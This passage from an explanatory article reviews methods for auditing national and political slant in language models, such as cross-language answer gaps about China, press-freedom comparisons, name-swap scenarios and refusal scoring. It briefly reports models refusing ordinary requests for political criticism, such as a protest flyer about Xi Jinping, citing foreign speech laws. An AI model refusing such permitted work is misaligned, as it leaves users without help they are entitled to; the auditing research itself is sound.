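The extra text changed Llama's answers more in Chinese than in English. If commercial models learned from similar text, their answers should also be more favourable to China's government in Chinese. The fourth study tested this on GPT-3.5 in late 2023. Nine research assistants fluent in Chinese read pairs of answers, one to a Chinese question and one to its English equivalent. The researchers translated one answer in each pair so that both were in the same language. For questions about China, the assistants picked the answer to the Chinese question as more favourable 75.3 per cent of the time. For other questions the figure was 52.8 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from chance.

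A larger version used judge models and 828 questions about six countries. On questions about China, the judges rated the answer to the Chinese prompt as warmer 68.8 per cent of the time for Claude 3 Sonnet, 88.2 per cent for Claude 3 Opus, 72.6 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 84.0 per cent for GPT-4o. The larger model in each company's pair had the higher percentage. These percentages count a slight difference in warmth the same as a large one. Several models also gave warmer answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States.

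The fifth study used 822 questions from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. Real people had written all of them, and each mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. The four models were again more favourable in Chinese. The researchers also read a sample of 98 Chinese-language requests about Chinese politics. Of these, 29 asked for information or an opinion and 46 asked the model to write something, such as a school essay, so slanted answers may often reach people who never used the model.

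All these commercial models are old, and the researchers wrote in Good Authority that the companies had essentially retired them. The website's *Model Audit* puts the 828 questions to nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. All nine are still more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions when questioned in Chinese. Unlike the paper, the website drops any question that a model refused in either language, so its results cover only questions the model answered in both. Waight and colleagues state on the site that two of them have financial interests in AI-related companies, but the results hardly make those companies look good.

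### Press freedom in 37 countries

The sixth study tested whether the pattern extends beyond China. It covered 37 countries, such as Vietnam, Turkey and Denmark, that are each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of their official language. That rule excludes languages like Spanish, whose speakers read the press of many countries. The researchers put about 134 questions per country to four GPT and Claude models, in English and in the official language.

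In countries with the least press freedom, answers in the national language tended to be more favorable to those in power than answers in English. In countries with the most press freedom, the answers differed little or the English ones were more favorable. The pattern held when the researchers measured press freedom with V-Dem's indicators instead of the World Press Freedom Index, and when they used Spanish instead of English as the comparison language. With Chinese as the comparison language, it held for every model except Claude Sonnet.

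The most useful check involved questions about the United States in the same 37 languages, and the link with press freedom generally disappeared on those questions. This suggests that poor language skills don't explain the link. A model that writes Turkmen or Tajik badly might fall back on bland, polite answers, which would look like favour towards the government, but it should then be just as polite about the United States.

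*Cross-National Audit*, on the same website, finds the same relationship in newer models. It plots China as an extra reference point, which is why Good Authority counted 38 countries. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6 per cent of the questions, compared with 2.5 per cent for GPT-5.5, so DeepSeek's result covers only about two-thirds of the questions.

This is a correlation, and only ten of the 37 countries fall in the two least free categories. Those ten differ from Denmark in many other ways. For example, exiles and foreign correspondents may have written much of the English text about Turkmenistan, which could make the English answers unusually harsh. But the finding depends little on disputed ratings. If Reporters Without Borders scored India somewhat too low, the overall trend would barely change.

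### What the gap cancels

A cross-language gap needs no agreed answer about the country. Suppose that the favourability of an answer is the sum of three parts:

favourability = what the country deserves + the model's slant in every language + the effect of this language

Subtracting the score of a model's English answer from the score of its Chinese answer cancels out the correct score, so two experts who disagree about whether China is an autocracy can still agree on the size of the gap. But the subtraction also cancels out any slant the two answers share, so a model that praises a government equally in both languages has a gap of zero. The gap also doesn't show which answer is closer to the truth.

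DeepSeek V4 Pro shows that a small gap between languages can hide a slant present in both. The judges in the *Model Audit* preferred its Chinese answers about China 59 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no gap. The gap is small because its English answers are already strongly favourable, describing China's political system as "whole-process people's democracy" and its legal system as "fundamentally fair and just". Alali and colleagues found something similar in an earlier DeepSeek model. Stances reversed between languages in 36.7 per cent of the cases they examined, but DeepSeek's answers to the relevant questions always supported the Chinese government's position, however they prompted it.

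### Putting models and languages on one scale

The repair is to compare models with each other as well as with themselves. *Cross-Model Audit*, another page on the project's website, treats every pairing of a model and a language as a player in a tournament. A player wins a match when a judge model finds its answer more favourable to the country in question. The Bradley-Terry model then gives each player i a strength, λ_i, such that:

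P(i beats j) = exp(λ_i) / (exp(λ_i) + exp(λ_j))

The odds that player i beats player j (the chance of a win divided by the chance of a loss) are exp(λ_i − λ_j), where λ is a player's strength. Two equally strong players therefore each win half their matches against each other. Odds multiply along a chain of players, so we can compare two players who never met.

An invented example about China has three players: model X in Chinese, model X in English and model Y in English. X in Chinese beats X in English 60 per cent of the time (odds of 1.5), and X in English beats Y in English 90 per cent of the time (odds of 9). The odds that X in Chinese beats Y in English are then 1.5 × 9 = 13.5, or a 93 per cent chance.

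If Y in English has a strength of 0, X in English has a strength of ln 9 = 2.20 and X in Chinese has a strength of ln 13.5 = 2.60. The three strengths average 1.60, and subtracting 1.60 from each makes their average zero.

| Player | Strength λ | Odds against an average player |
|---|---|---|
| X in Chinese | 1.00 | 2.7 |
| X in English | 0.60 | 1.8 |
| Y in English | −1.60 | 0.2 |

X has a small gap between languages, but both its entries are far above Y's. Suppose that Y in Chinese beats Y in English 80 per cent of the time, or with odds of 4 to 1. Y has the larger gap, but X in English would still beat Y in Chinese about 69 per cent of the time, or with odds of 9 to 4. An auditor who looked only at gaps would wrongly call Y the more slanted model.

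Subtracting 1.60 from every strength changed none of the probabilities, because they depend only on differences between strengths. The same problem arises when all democracy experts share a shift. Zero is the average player, so the scale can't show whether every model is too kind to China. Both languages are fitted together because separate fits for Chinese and English would each have their own arbitrary zero. Only the matches between a model's own Chinese and English versions connect the two languages.

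The real tournament has nine models in two languages, or 18 players for each country. Within each language, every model is compared with two others on all 828 questions, and it is also compared with itself in the other language. The results never fit the formula exactly, so the software estimates the strengths that make the results most probable.

DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked as the most pro-China model in both languages. Its odds of being judged more favourable to China than an average model were about 40 to 1, equivalent to winning about 98 per cent of comparisons. The average includes DeepSeek's own entries, so its lead over the other models is even larger. The odds measure how consistently the judges found its answers more favourable, so a modest but reliable difference could also produce them. One of the two judges, DeepSeek V3.2, was also one of the models being compared.

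Waight and colleagues had already compared models more simply, holding the language constant. DeepSeek-R1 was more favourable to China than GPT-4o was on 99 per cent of the questions. GPT-4o was more favourable on questions about the United States, Britain and Germany.

### Language and origin together

Yang and colleagues audited models that accept images, varying both the developer's country and the language of the question. The table shows how often answers contained framing that advanced the Chinese government's account.

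| Models | English prompts | Chinese prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Seven from China | 7.1% | 18.7% |
| Two from elsewhere | 1.6% | 6.4% |

The two models from outside China produced about as much of this framing in Chinese as the Chinese models did in English. After adjusting for model origin and task type, prompting in Chinese multiplied the odds of it by 3.67 (95% interval 3.20 to 4.20). The effect was similar in both groups of models, so language and origin seem to act more or less independently.

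There is stronger evidence for an effect of the question's language than for an effect of the developer's country. The language effect appeared in every model and with both judge models. The country effect ranged from a factor of 1.6 to 3.2 depending on the judge. With only two models from outside China, it was not statistically significant when each model, rather than each answer, counted as one observation.

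The developer's country matters more for other outcomes, such as refusals in Pan and Xu's audit and texts about Uyghurs and Tibet in Lim and Röttger's. Slant therefore follows both the language of the question and the developer's country, and an audit in one language will miss part of it.

### Is state media the reason?

People who write in Chinese may think better of China's government than people who write about it in English. A model that learned from both groups would then answer differently in each language, even without any propaganda. The Llama experiment partly supports this, because ordinary web text also made the answers more favourable, even after the researchers removed pages that closely resembled the state articles. But scripted news had a larger effect, which a difference of opinion between the two groups doesn't explain.

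In the 37-country study, using the national language did not make answers more favourable to the freest countries. This is even harder to reconcile with simple national pride, because if people everywhere wrote more kindly about their own country, answers in Danish should favour Denmark. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of LLM-based Public Opinion Simulation* (2025), which adds some weaker evidence, tested how well models could reproduce the answers of Chinese survey respondents. Switching the prompts to Chinese brought no consistent improvement, although it helped most models on questions about capitalism. Chinese prompts should have helped more if they made models answer as ordinary Chinese people would.

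Still, nobody can fully separate public opinion from state influence. Censors delete criticism before it reaches the training data, and people who read only approved news may come to agree with it. The "ordinary" Chinese text in the Llama experiment had already passed through this censorship. A defender of the Chinese government could reply that English text is also filtered, for example by editors who prefer bad news about China.

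Alternatively, the model may use the language as a clue about its reader. A question in simplified Chinese probably comes from someone in China, who may expect the official account or face trouble for reading anything else. Vals AI's test fits this explanation, since some models became more pro-China when told they were working for a company in mainland China.

Models sometimes apply foreign speech laws. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports on tests that Meta's Oversight Board ran from Australia. Ten models refused 34 per cent of requests for political criticism when the target was in a country with restrictive speech laws, and 14 per cent when it was in a freer one. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but wrote all five about Donald Trump. When Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused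 to criticise the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, its reasoning nearly always cited criminal penalties or laws against insulting the monarch. The board varied the target of the criticism, so its tests don't show that writing in Chinese has the same effect.

The Llama experiment provides the best evidence against this explanation. After training on scripted news in simplified Chinese, the model also became more favourable to China's government in traditional Chinese and Japanese, and to a lesser extent in Korean. The effect was largest where the writing system overlaps most with simplified Chinese. A model that adapted to its reader's politics would be unlikely to give Beijing's account to someone writing in Japanese or in the traditional characters used in Taiwan. The experiment shows that training text alone can make a model's slant differ between languages, though larger commercial models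 may also adapt to their readers.

*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gave models one of five Argentine political identities, such as Peronist or libertarian, and asked them the same questions in English, Spanish and French. Language still affected the answers when the identity was stated, which should not have happened if language mattered only as a clue to someone's politics. Qwen-2.5 showed clear shifts between languages under four of the identities but none without an identity. The test is indirect because the identity was assigned to the model, not to its reader.

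Some language effects are probably unrelated to governments. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models leaned furthest towards the libertarian left in English and gave more centrist or right-leaning answers in Turkish, Slovenian and Romanian. Turkey's press is much less free than Slovenia's, so state control is unlikely to explain both shifts. The paper suggests they may come from differences in translation, in the cultural assumptions of the training text and in how well a model handles each language. Translation is a weaker explanation for the results about China, because similar questions about Britain and the United States showed no clear gap.

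### Does the gap begin before post-training?

Bladon argues that national preferences come mainly from post-training, which seems to contradict Waight and colleagues. Bladon's test describes 79 invented incidents, such as one country shooting down another's aircraft, and asks the model which country acted more justifiably. In English, the pretrained version of Qwen 2.5 showed no clear preference for or against China, but after post-training its odds of siding with China were about 18 to 1.

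But the figures for Chinese prompts suggest that pretraining matters too. All seven pretrained models moved towards China when the prompts changed from English to Chinese. The average shift was small, multiplying the odds by about 1.4, but all seven would move in the same direction by chance less than 2 per cent of the time. Post-training made the shifts larger and less consistent. Five of the post-trained models moved towards China and two moved away, including Qwen, which was already so favourable to China in English that it had little room to move further.

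The two findings are compatible if post-training largely determines which country a model favours, while the pretraining text gives each language its own slant. Bladon's data can't confirm this, partly because Claude translated the incidents into Chinese in the style of Xinhua, the state news agency, and a model might respond to that style as well as to the language. Mistral shifted the most, mainly when the incident was in Chinese. Putting the question in Chinese too added little. Mistral's figures are also the least reliable, because it seldom gave either of the permitted answers in English. Its shift towards France in French is unreliable for the same reason.

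The study's design may also explain why Salnikov and colleagues found only marginal differences between languages. They gave the models both national viewpoints to choose from, so the models had less need to draw on their training data in each language. They also used Google Translate, which would not have added a news agency's style.

An auditor could separate the remaining explanations by varying the language and the stated reader independently, attributing some Chinese questions to a reader in Taipei and some English ones to a reader in Beijing. If the answers changed with the stated reader, the model would be adapting to its audience, which a developer could change in post-training. If they changed with the language, the cause would more likely lie in the training text, and telling the model who is asking would not remove the slant.

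## How can slant be measured when no answer is agreed to be correct?

An auditor who asks every model "Is India a democracy?" in every language still has no agreed answer to score the responses against. Four methods work without one. The auditor can compare two models' ratings of each other's countries, swap the countries' names in a scenario, use the range of expert ratings instead of a single index, or check whether an answer reports the dispute and holds similar countries to the same standard.

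### The double difference

Suppose a company in country a builds model A, and a company in country b builds model B. Both models rate press freedom in both countries from 0 to 100, and each rating is a sum:

rating = the country's true level + the model's general leniency + home bias (for its own country only)

Write T for a country's true level, L for a model's leniency and H for its home bias. The four ratings are then:

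| | Country a | Country b |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | T_a + L_A + H_A | T_b + L_A |
| Model B | T_a + L_B | T_b + L_B + H_B |

Subtracting B's rating of country a from A's removes T_a and leaves L_A − L_B + H_A. Doing the same for country b removes T_b and leaves L_A − L_B − H_B. Subtracting the second result from the first removes both leniencies:

(A on a − B on a) − (A on b − B on b) = H_A + H_B

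This is the double difference. Two people who disagree completely about how free either country's press is will still get the same figure.

In an invented example, A gives its own country 45 and country b 60, while B gives country a 25 and its own country 70. The double difference is (45 − 25) − (60 − 70) = 20 + 10 = 30. The two home biases therefore add up to 30 points, even though A rates its own country below country b.

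The same calculation works on Lim and Röttger's English results. On American issues, the American models' net scores were 13 points higher than the Chinese models', and on Chinese issues they were 9 points lower, so the double difference is 22 points.

The total does not show how much each model contributed. It also includes any tendency to mark down the rival country, which the equation above leaves out. A third model's ratings can separate these parts if that model is as lenient as A and B and has no stake in either country. Suppose the third model rates country a at 28 and country b at 62. A rates country a 17 points higher than the third model does, and B rates country b 8 points higher. The other 5 points of the total come from marking down the rival, since B rates country a 3 points lower than the third model does and A rates country b 2 points lower.

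This division depends on how lenient the third model is. If it is 5 points more lenient than the other two, the fair comparison figures are 23 and 57. The home biases then become 22 and 13, and both models are slightly generous to their rivals, by 5 points in all, so the total is still 30. An auditor should therefore compare the three models' leniency on countries where none of them has a stake.

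Researchers have studied sports judges in much the same way. *National Bias of International Gymnastics Judges during the 2013–2016 Olympic Cycle* (Heiniger and Mercier, 2018) treats a judge's mark as the sum of the performance's true quality, the judge's general tendency to mark high or low, a bonus for compatriots, a penalty for the compatriots' closest competitors and a random error. In men's artistic gymnastics, the average bonus was 0.43 times the typical judging error, and 0.68 times for the top eight finalists. Trampoline and acrobatics judges showed no such bonus, and judges did not significantly penalise their compatriots' competitors in any discipline.

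Heiniger and Mercier had too few independently checked scores, so they treated the panel's median mark as the true quality. They warn that a judge who looks biased may only have disagreed with the rest of the panel, especially if the judge marked just one or two compatriots. This problem always applies to a model, because it has only one home country.

Credit-rating agencies are a closer comparison because they rate countries. Fuchs and Gehring's *The Home Bias in Sovereign Ratings* examined ratings of up to 143 governments by nine agencies based in six countries between 1990 and 2013. It found that, after allowing for economic and political conditions, agencies rated their home country almost one step too high on a 21-step scale. Moody's gave the United States its top rating, while the Chinese agency Dagong put it five steps lower.

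Agencies also gave higher ratings to countries whose languages resembled their own, whereas geopolitical ties had no robust effect. So a third model may favor one side even if its government has no stake in the dispute. An Irish model, for example, could be a poor choice for judging between an American and a Chinese one because Ireland, though militarily neutral, shares a language with the United States. It would be safer to use several third models from different regions and check whether the division changes.

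The equation also assumes that a model is equally lenient to every country, which was not true of the models that Loaiza and colleagues tested on press freedom. They estimate that Falcon would rate a country that scores 30 on the index about 2 points higher than DeepSeek would, but a country that scores 80 about 23 points lower. If those were the two models' home countries, the double difference would be about 25 points even without any home bias.

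An auditor can correct for this without an index by plotting A's ratings against B's for all the countries that are home to neither model and fitting a trend line. Home bias is the distance of the two home countries from that line. The scatter of the other countries around it shows how large a distance could arise by chance.

### Swapping the countries' names

A name swap needs only one model, and any systematic difference between the model's answers to the two versions of the prompt must come from the names. The most thorough test of this kind is *Poli-Bias*, published in August 2026.

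Abboud and colleagues wrote 61 scenarios with help from international law researchers. In one, Russia's armed forces drop a 2,000-pound bomb on an apartment building in "Eastville" in 2028 and kill 106 Ukrainian civilians. In the paired version, Ukraine drops the bomb and the victims are Russian. The model has to classify the act under international law, defend the attacker, argue the victim's case or rate the severity from 1 to 10.

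Sixteen pairs of countries were real rivals. Half had recent armed clashes, such as Russia and Ukraine, and half had political tensions, such as China and the United States. Another 16 pairs served as controls. Eight were pairs of real countries without a serious recent conflict, such as France and Germany, and eight were pairs of invented countries, such as Estrygon and Barataria. Seven open-weight models each answered 800 pairs of prompts.

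A judge model, Claude Opus 4.5, compared the two answers in each pair and scored how unevenly they treated the countries, from 0 to 3 on each of five dimensions:

- framing, meaning loaded or neutral wording
- severity, or how serious the harm appears
- argument, or how fully the answer makes each side's case
- normative reasoning, or which legal standards the answer applies
- attribution, or whom the answer holds responsible

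The total therefore runs from 0 to 15. The table gives each model's average.

| Model | Origin | Rival countries | Controls | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | United States | 2.87 | 2.23 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-4-31B | United States | 2.95 | 2.45 | 0.50 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | France | 3.78 | 2.90 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | China | 4.16 | 2.43 | 1.73 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | United States | 4.53 | 3.75 | 0.78 |
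| MiniMax-M2.7 | China | 4.95 | 3.63 | 1.32 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | China | 4.96 | 2.85 | 2.11 |

Every model treated rivals less evenly than controls, and each difference was statistically significant. The last column matters most, because two long answers always differ somewhat. When the researchers reworded only the opening line, without swapping the countries, a sample of the rival pairs still averaged 2.54, compared with 3.78 after a swap.

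Framing increased the most from controls to rivals in six of the seven models. The models' own severity ratings, which need no judge, also differed more between the two versions for rivals (0.37 points on average) than for controls (0.22).

The clearest link between a model's origin and its scores involves China. The two Qwen models, which are Chinese, scored 1.63 and 2.43 points higher on pairs that included China than on other rival pairs. The difference was at most 0.55 for the other five models, including MiniMax, which is also Chinese. These scores measure how uneven the answers were but not which side they favoured, so they do not prove that the Qwen models were biased towards China.

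Much of Qwen's unevenness comes from rejecting the premise in only one version of a pair. On pairs where Qwen3.5-122B accepted the premise both times, its score for rivals fell from 4.96 to 3.27. Rejecting one version isn't necessarily favouritism, because a model that knows how two countries behave may find one version plausible and the other absurd. Telling the models to assume the stated facts were true lowered the Qwen scores by 1.08 and 0.58 points.

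The method's main weakness is that it assumes the names are irrelevant, but real names come with a history. Invented names have no history, but using them also removes the preferences that the auditor wants to find. Invented names aren't perfectly neutral either, since 76 per cent of the answer pairs that favoured one side favoured Aurelia over Ferrum.

In the same count for real countries, with all seven models pooled, answers favoured Ukraine over Russia 86 per cent of the time and the United States over China 76 per cent of the time. The judge may have contributed to this, because in a smaller sample the share favouring the United States over China fell from 79 to 54 per cent when the researchers hid the names from the judge.

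Abboud and colleagues also tried stating the user's nationality. This often changed the answers, but only one model showed a significant tendency to favour the user's country.

A test can avoid absurd premises by using text that either side could plausibly have written. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, used real motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments to test models for bias towards particular parties. The models, all fairly old, were biased against right-wing conservative parties. An auditor could test for national slant by attributing the same paragraph of a press law to different governments.

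### The developers' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic also compare answers to matched requests, but they change the political side instead of the country. For each of 100 topics, OpenAI wrote five versions of a question, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A grader model checks whether each answer dismisses the user's view, amplifies it, presents political opinions as the model's own, covers only one of several legitimate perspectives, or refuses without good reason.

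The scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The worst of the four OpenAI models tested, o3, scored 0.138, and the two GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than the older ones. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero, so a low score is hard to interpret without a baseline like the *Poli-Bias* controls.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one about healthcare from a Democratic perspective and one from a Republican perspective. Its main measure is whether the model helps both sides equally well. The scores were 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports 95 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 for Claude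 Sonnet 4.6. Claude graded the 2025 comparison and a GPT-5 model graded OpenAI's test, so each company used its own model to judge its own products.

"Equally well" also needs a careful definition. According to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude Appendix*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

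These tests are harder to interpret than a name swap. Two swapped scenarios contain the same facts, so the answers should match. But the evidence for one healthcare policy may be stronger than the evidence for another, in which case two fair essays would not be equally persuasive. Both tests also concentrate on American politics, and a model could treat Democrats and Republicans fairly and still favour the United States over China. OpenAI mentions early results suggesting that its five kinds of bias are consistent across regions, but those results don't measure preferences between countries.

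### A range instead of a single rating

Auditors who want to use expert ratings can accept any rating within V-Dem's uncertainty interval, and either label for a borderline country.

Relying on labels without their underlying scores can mislead an auditor. In an example from Our World in Data, Regimes of the World once classed Zambia as an electoral autocracy from 1994 to 2004, with a score of 0.49, and as an electoral democracy from 2005 to 2007, although the score had barely passed 0.5. An auditor who used only the labels would mark "Zambia is a democracy" wrong for 2004 and right for 2005.

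V-Dem's intervals reflect only the error in V-Dem's own estimates, so the auditor should repeat the test with other indices. It is better to ask the model each project's own questions and calculate home bias separately for each index, because the scales measure different things and comparing their scores directly would be misleading.

Suppose an Indian model's home bias is 12 points under V-Dem, 7 under Freedom House and 1 under the EIU. The finding then depends on which index's rating of India the reader accepts. If all three figures were close to 10, a critic would have to reject all three indices to dismiss the finding.

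This method assumes that a fair answer lies within the experts' range, and it fails if all the experts share a bias. It is also least informative about the countries that experts dispute most, where it would be most useful, because the range is widest there. Adding a poor index widens the range further, so auditors should choose their indices before they see the results. Otherwise, they could excuse almost any answer by finding one more index.

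A model can also be slanted while every rating stays within the range. It might place its home country near the upper bound on every question and that country's rivals near the lower bound. To detect this, the auditor can record each rating's position in the range, from 0 at the lower bound to 1 at the upper, and compare the home country's average position with that of other countries.

### Reporting the dispute and keeping one standard

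Even if experts disagree about India, an auditor can establish what each project says about it. The auditor can then check whether an answer mentions the disagreement, reports each position correctly and explains why the experts disagree.

In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, an essay that preceded the survey experiment on American issues, Stray (2025) takes a similar standard from Wikipedia. Its editors aim for text that all the major participants in a dispute can agree presents their views accurately and as completely as the context allows.

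Stray asked a small Llama model whether the war in Gaza was a genocide. One answer concluded that it was not, another that it might be, and a third gave arguments for each view. Stray expects the third to come closest to equal approval from both sides, but suggests that even the best possible answer might satisfy only 20 per cent of each side. Low approval on such a subject is therefore weak evidence of slant.

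An auditor can also test for double standards. Suppose a model calls India a democracy because its elections are competitive. The auditor can then check whether the model applies the same criterion to countries in a similar position, such as Hungary, Indonesia and Mexico, which all score slightly higher than India on V-Dem's electoral index. If the model calls Hungary an autocracy because of pressure on the press, it has applied different standards to the two countries, and the auditor can show this without deciding which standard is better.

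The comparison assumes that the countries are alike in the respects that matter. Someone could reply that India's elections are more competitive than Hungary's, or that having a federal system matters. Using several comparison countries helps, as does asking the model to explain the difference in its answers. A good explanation should hold when the auditor applies it to a fourth or fifth country.

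Models should apply the same standard to every country when reporting disputes, rather than calling their home country's status "debated" and stating every other country's as fact. For example, none of the rating projects described earlier counts China as a democracy, so it would be false to say that they disagree about it. An accurate answer would report their agreement and add that the Chinese government defends a different conception of democracy.

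A model can pass a consistency test if it judges every country by a standard that favors its home country. A Chinese model might rate all governments by how much they reduce poverty, and an American one by how well they protect free speech, and both would pass. The auditor should also record which criterion each model uses when it isn't given one, and how well its home country does by that criterion.

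### Treating models as coders

Anchoring vignettes can help explain why a model rates its home country highly. In a hypothetical example, experts give the country a 1 for press freedom on a scale from 0 to 4, and the model gives it a 3. The auditor writes a short description of the country's press from a published report, such as Freedom House's, without naming the country. The model gives this description a 2. When the auditor adds the country's name, the model's average score over many tries rises to 2.5.

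The two-point gap has three parts. One point comes from how the model reads the scale, since it scored the unnamed description higher than the experts scored the country. Half a point comes from the country's name. The other half point comes from what else the model has learned about the country, perhaps partly from text written by the state. Only the first part is unrelated to slant. The auditor can check this by having the model score vignettes about other countries, where equal leniency would show that the model is a lenient coder in general.

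The split is approximate, because a name also supplies facts that the description left out. The model may also recognise the country without its name. When Abboud and colleagues replaced only the country names in a set of answers, one judge model still identified both countries in over 40 per cent of the pairs with real rivals. After they also disguised leaders, capitals and other identifying details, the figure was about 10 per cent.

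Unlike human coders, language models can score every vignette and every country in every language, and an auditor can start a new conversation for each score so that earlier answers don't influence later ones. But a hundred answers from one model are not equivalent to answers from a hundred independent coders. Different models also learn from much of the same text, so their errors are not independent. A measurement model like V-Dem's, which assumes that coders' errors are mostly independent, would therefore understate the uncertainty in the language models' average score.

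### Does equal treatment lead to false balance?

Critics can reasonably worry that an audit will reward false balance, which means giving a weak claim the same standing as a strong one. Some measures would. For example, one of Anthropic's secondary measures counts how often answers acknowledge opposing views, which Claude Opus 4.1 did 46 per cent of the time. This measure and Aleph Alpha's score for balance make sense for a disputed policy but not for a settled question about Tiananmen.

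The methods above mostly avoid this problem because they test whether a model applies the same standards to different countries, even if the verdicts differ. For example, a single definition of press freedom gives very different results for Norway and North Korea. A name swap requires matching conclusions only because both versions contain the same facts, and a double difference doesn't require any particular answer.

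The risk is greater when an auditor asks whether an answer represents every side. Stray would include only significant positions, meaning those that many people hold or that affect many people, and points out that Wikipedia also excludes fringe views. An answer that hedged on whether the Earth is round would be tiresome. But counting supporters works badly in disputes between states, because a government that controls what a billion people read can win a large following for almost any claim.

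Auditors should separate the questions that the evidence settles from those it doesn't before they test for balance. On a settled question, a model may report that a government denies the facts, but it should not present the denial as an equally good account. Governments will object to some decisions about which questions are settled, but publishing the evidence for each decision at least gives them something specific to dispute.

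### What if every model has the same slant?

The double difference cannot detect a preference that all the models share. In the example with three models, adding 15 points to every rating of country a changes neither the total of 30 nor its division by the third model into 17, 8 and 5. This is a practical problem because all nine models in Alali and colleagues' study sided with Greece over Turkey in the Aegean.

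Swapping the countries' names can reveal a preference that all the models share, because it compares each model only with itself. In *Poli-Bias*, Greece and Turkey were among the pairs that the models treated most evenly. Of the answers that favoured one side, 61 per cent favoured Greece. That is a much weaker preference than in the other study, where all nine models sided with Greece. The difference may mean that the models side with Greece because of what they have learned about the Aegean dispute, rather than because they prefer Greece whatever the facts. The two studies used different models and tasks, however, so this is only a possibility.

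If the preference comes from what the models have learned, a name swap will fail to detect most of it, because the scenario supplies the facts. Expert ratings can reveal it when the experts have better information than the models. If the experts relied on the same incomplete record, all four methods could fail to detect the error.

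## Who should score the answers, and by what rules?

In all of these methods, somebody has to turn answers into numbers. One Chinese model evaded a question about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng and said that China is ruled by law. Pan and Xu scored this answer as completely inaccurate. Another auditor could call it a refusal, because it doesn't address Wei, or an endorsement, because it praises the legal system, and each choice would give the model a different score.

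Scoring usually takes four steps: separating out the refusals, translating where necessary, applying a rubric (the written rules for scoring), and averaging the results.

### Finding the refusals

Pan and Xu's annotators read the models' output and listed phrases typical of refusals. The researchers then counted an answer as a refusal if it contained one of these phrases and was no more than 100 characters long. The length limit excludes full answers that open with an apology, but it also misses long evasions. The reply about Wei is just over 100 characters in Chinese, so it was too long to count as a refusal.

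Keyword rules take little compute, and anyone can rerun them and get the same result, but they find only the wordings somebody thought to list. A judge model can instead label refusals by meaning. Abboud and colleagues had a judge model mark each answer as a full refusal, a partial refusal or neither, and record separately whether the answer rejected the question's premise. People agree almost perfectly about what counts as a refusal, so an auditor can check these labels against a small sample labeled by people.

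### What should a refusal count for?

Suppose an auditor asks two models 100 questions each about a government. An answer that endorses the official position scores +1, and one that criticises it scores −1. Model X refuses 40 questions and model Y refuses none.

| Model | Endorses | Criticises | Refuses | Score, refusals excluded | Score, refusals as 0 | Score, refusals as +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
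| X | 20 | 40 | 40 | −0.33 | −0.20 | +0.20 |
| Y | 45 | 55 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

X scores as less pro-government than Y under the first two rules but more pro-government under the third. If each refusal counts as w, X's score is −0.20 + 0.40w, which is higher than Y's when w is above 0.25.

Another problem with excluding refusals is that the two models' scores then cover different questions. Suppose Y endorsed the government on 35 of the 40 questions that X refused, but on the other 60 endorsed it 10 times and criticised it 50 times. Y would score −0.67 on those 60 questions against X's −0.33, so X is more pro-government on the questions that both models answered.

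Published audits use all of these rules. Ozerov lets readers of the Vals AI study switch between counting refusals as 0, counting them as +1 and leaving them out. In their original study, Waight and colleagues sent refusals to the judge model along with all the other answers. According to *Model Audit*, the judge model typically rated a refusal as less favourable than the substantive answer it was paired with.

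The rule can also change the order of real models. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on seven disputes between the United States and China, scoring answers from −2 (most pro-China) to +2 (most pro-American). ByteDance's Seed model took no side in 57.7 per cent of its answers. The researchers scored these abstentions as 0, which made DeepSeek the most pro-China model at −1.19. Seed averaged −1.70 when it did take a side, which works out at about −0.72 with the abstentions included. Seed produced about three-quarters of the abstentions in the study, so leaving them out changes the other models' scores much less and gives Seed a more pro-China score than DeepSeek.

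None of these rules is right for every refusal. Counting a refusal as +1 makes sense when a Chinese model won't discuss Tiananmen, but some models in *Model Audit* refused to assess foreign leaders on grounds of non-interference, which does little to help Beijing. Counting a refusal as 0 treats it like a balanced answer. It is better to publish the three shares (20, 40 and 40 for X) and show the ranking under each rule.

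### Every rubric has a standpoint

Ozerov's rubric counts an answer as leaning towards China if, among other things, it describes the government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective". Suppose an answer says that the government controls the internet tightly to preserve social stability. A liberal democrat would probably read that as criticism, but someone who puts order first could read it as praise. Ozerov's scores are useful to a European ministry that wants to know how its own citizens would see a model's answers. They can't show a Chinese official that the model is biased, because the official doesn't accept the standard.

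Waight and colleagues asked their judge models only "Which response reflects more positively on" the country. A judge doesn't have to decide whether an answer is true or whether the government deserves the portrayal, so people who disagree about China could often choose the same answer. These judgments can support a claim that a model describes China more favorably in Chinese than in English, but not that the Chinese answer is too favorable, because the more positive answer may also be the more accurate one.

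Raters can interpret even "positively" in different ways. The study's nine human raters had no codebook and relied on their general knowledge of politics. All had taken substantial courses on Chinese politics, grown up in China, or both. Raters with other backgrounds might have chosen differently.

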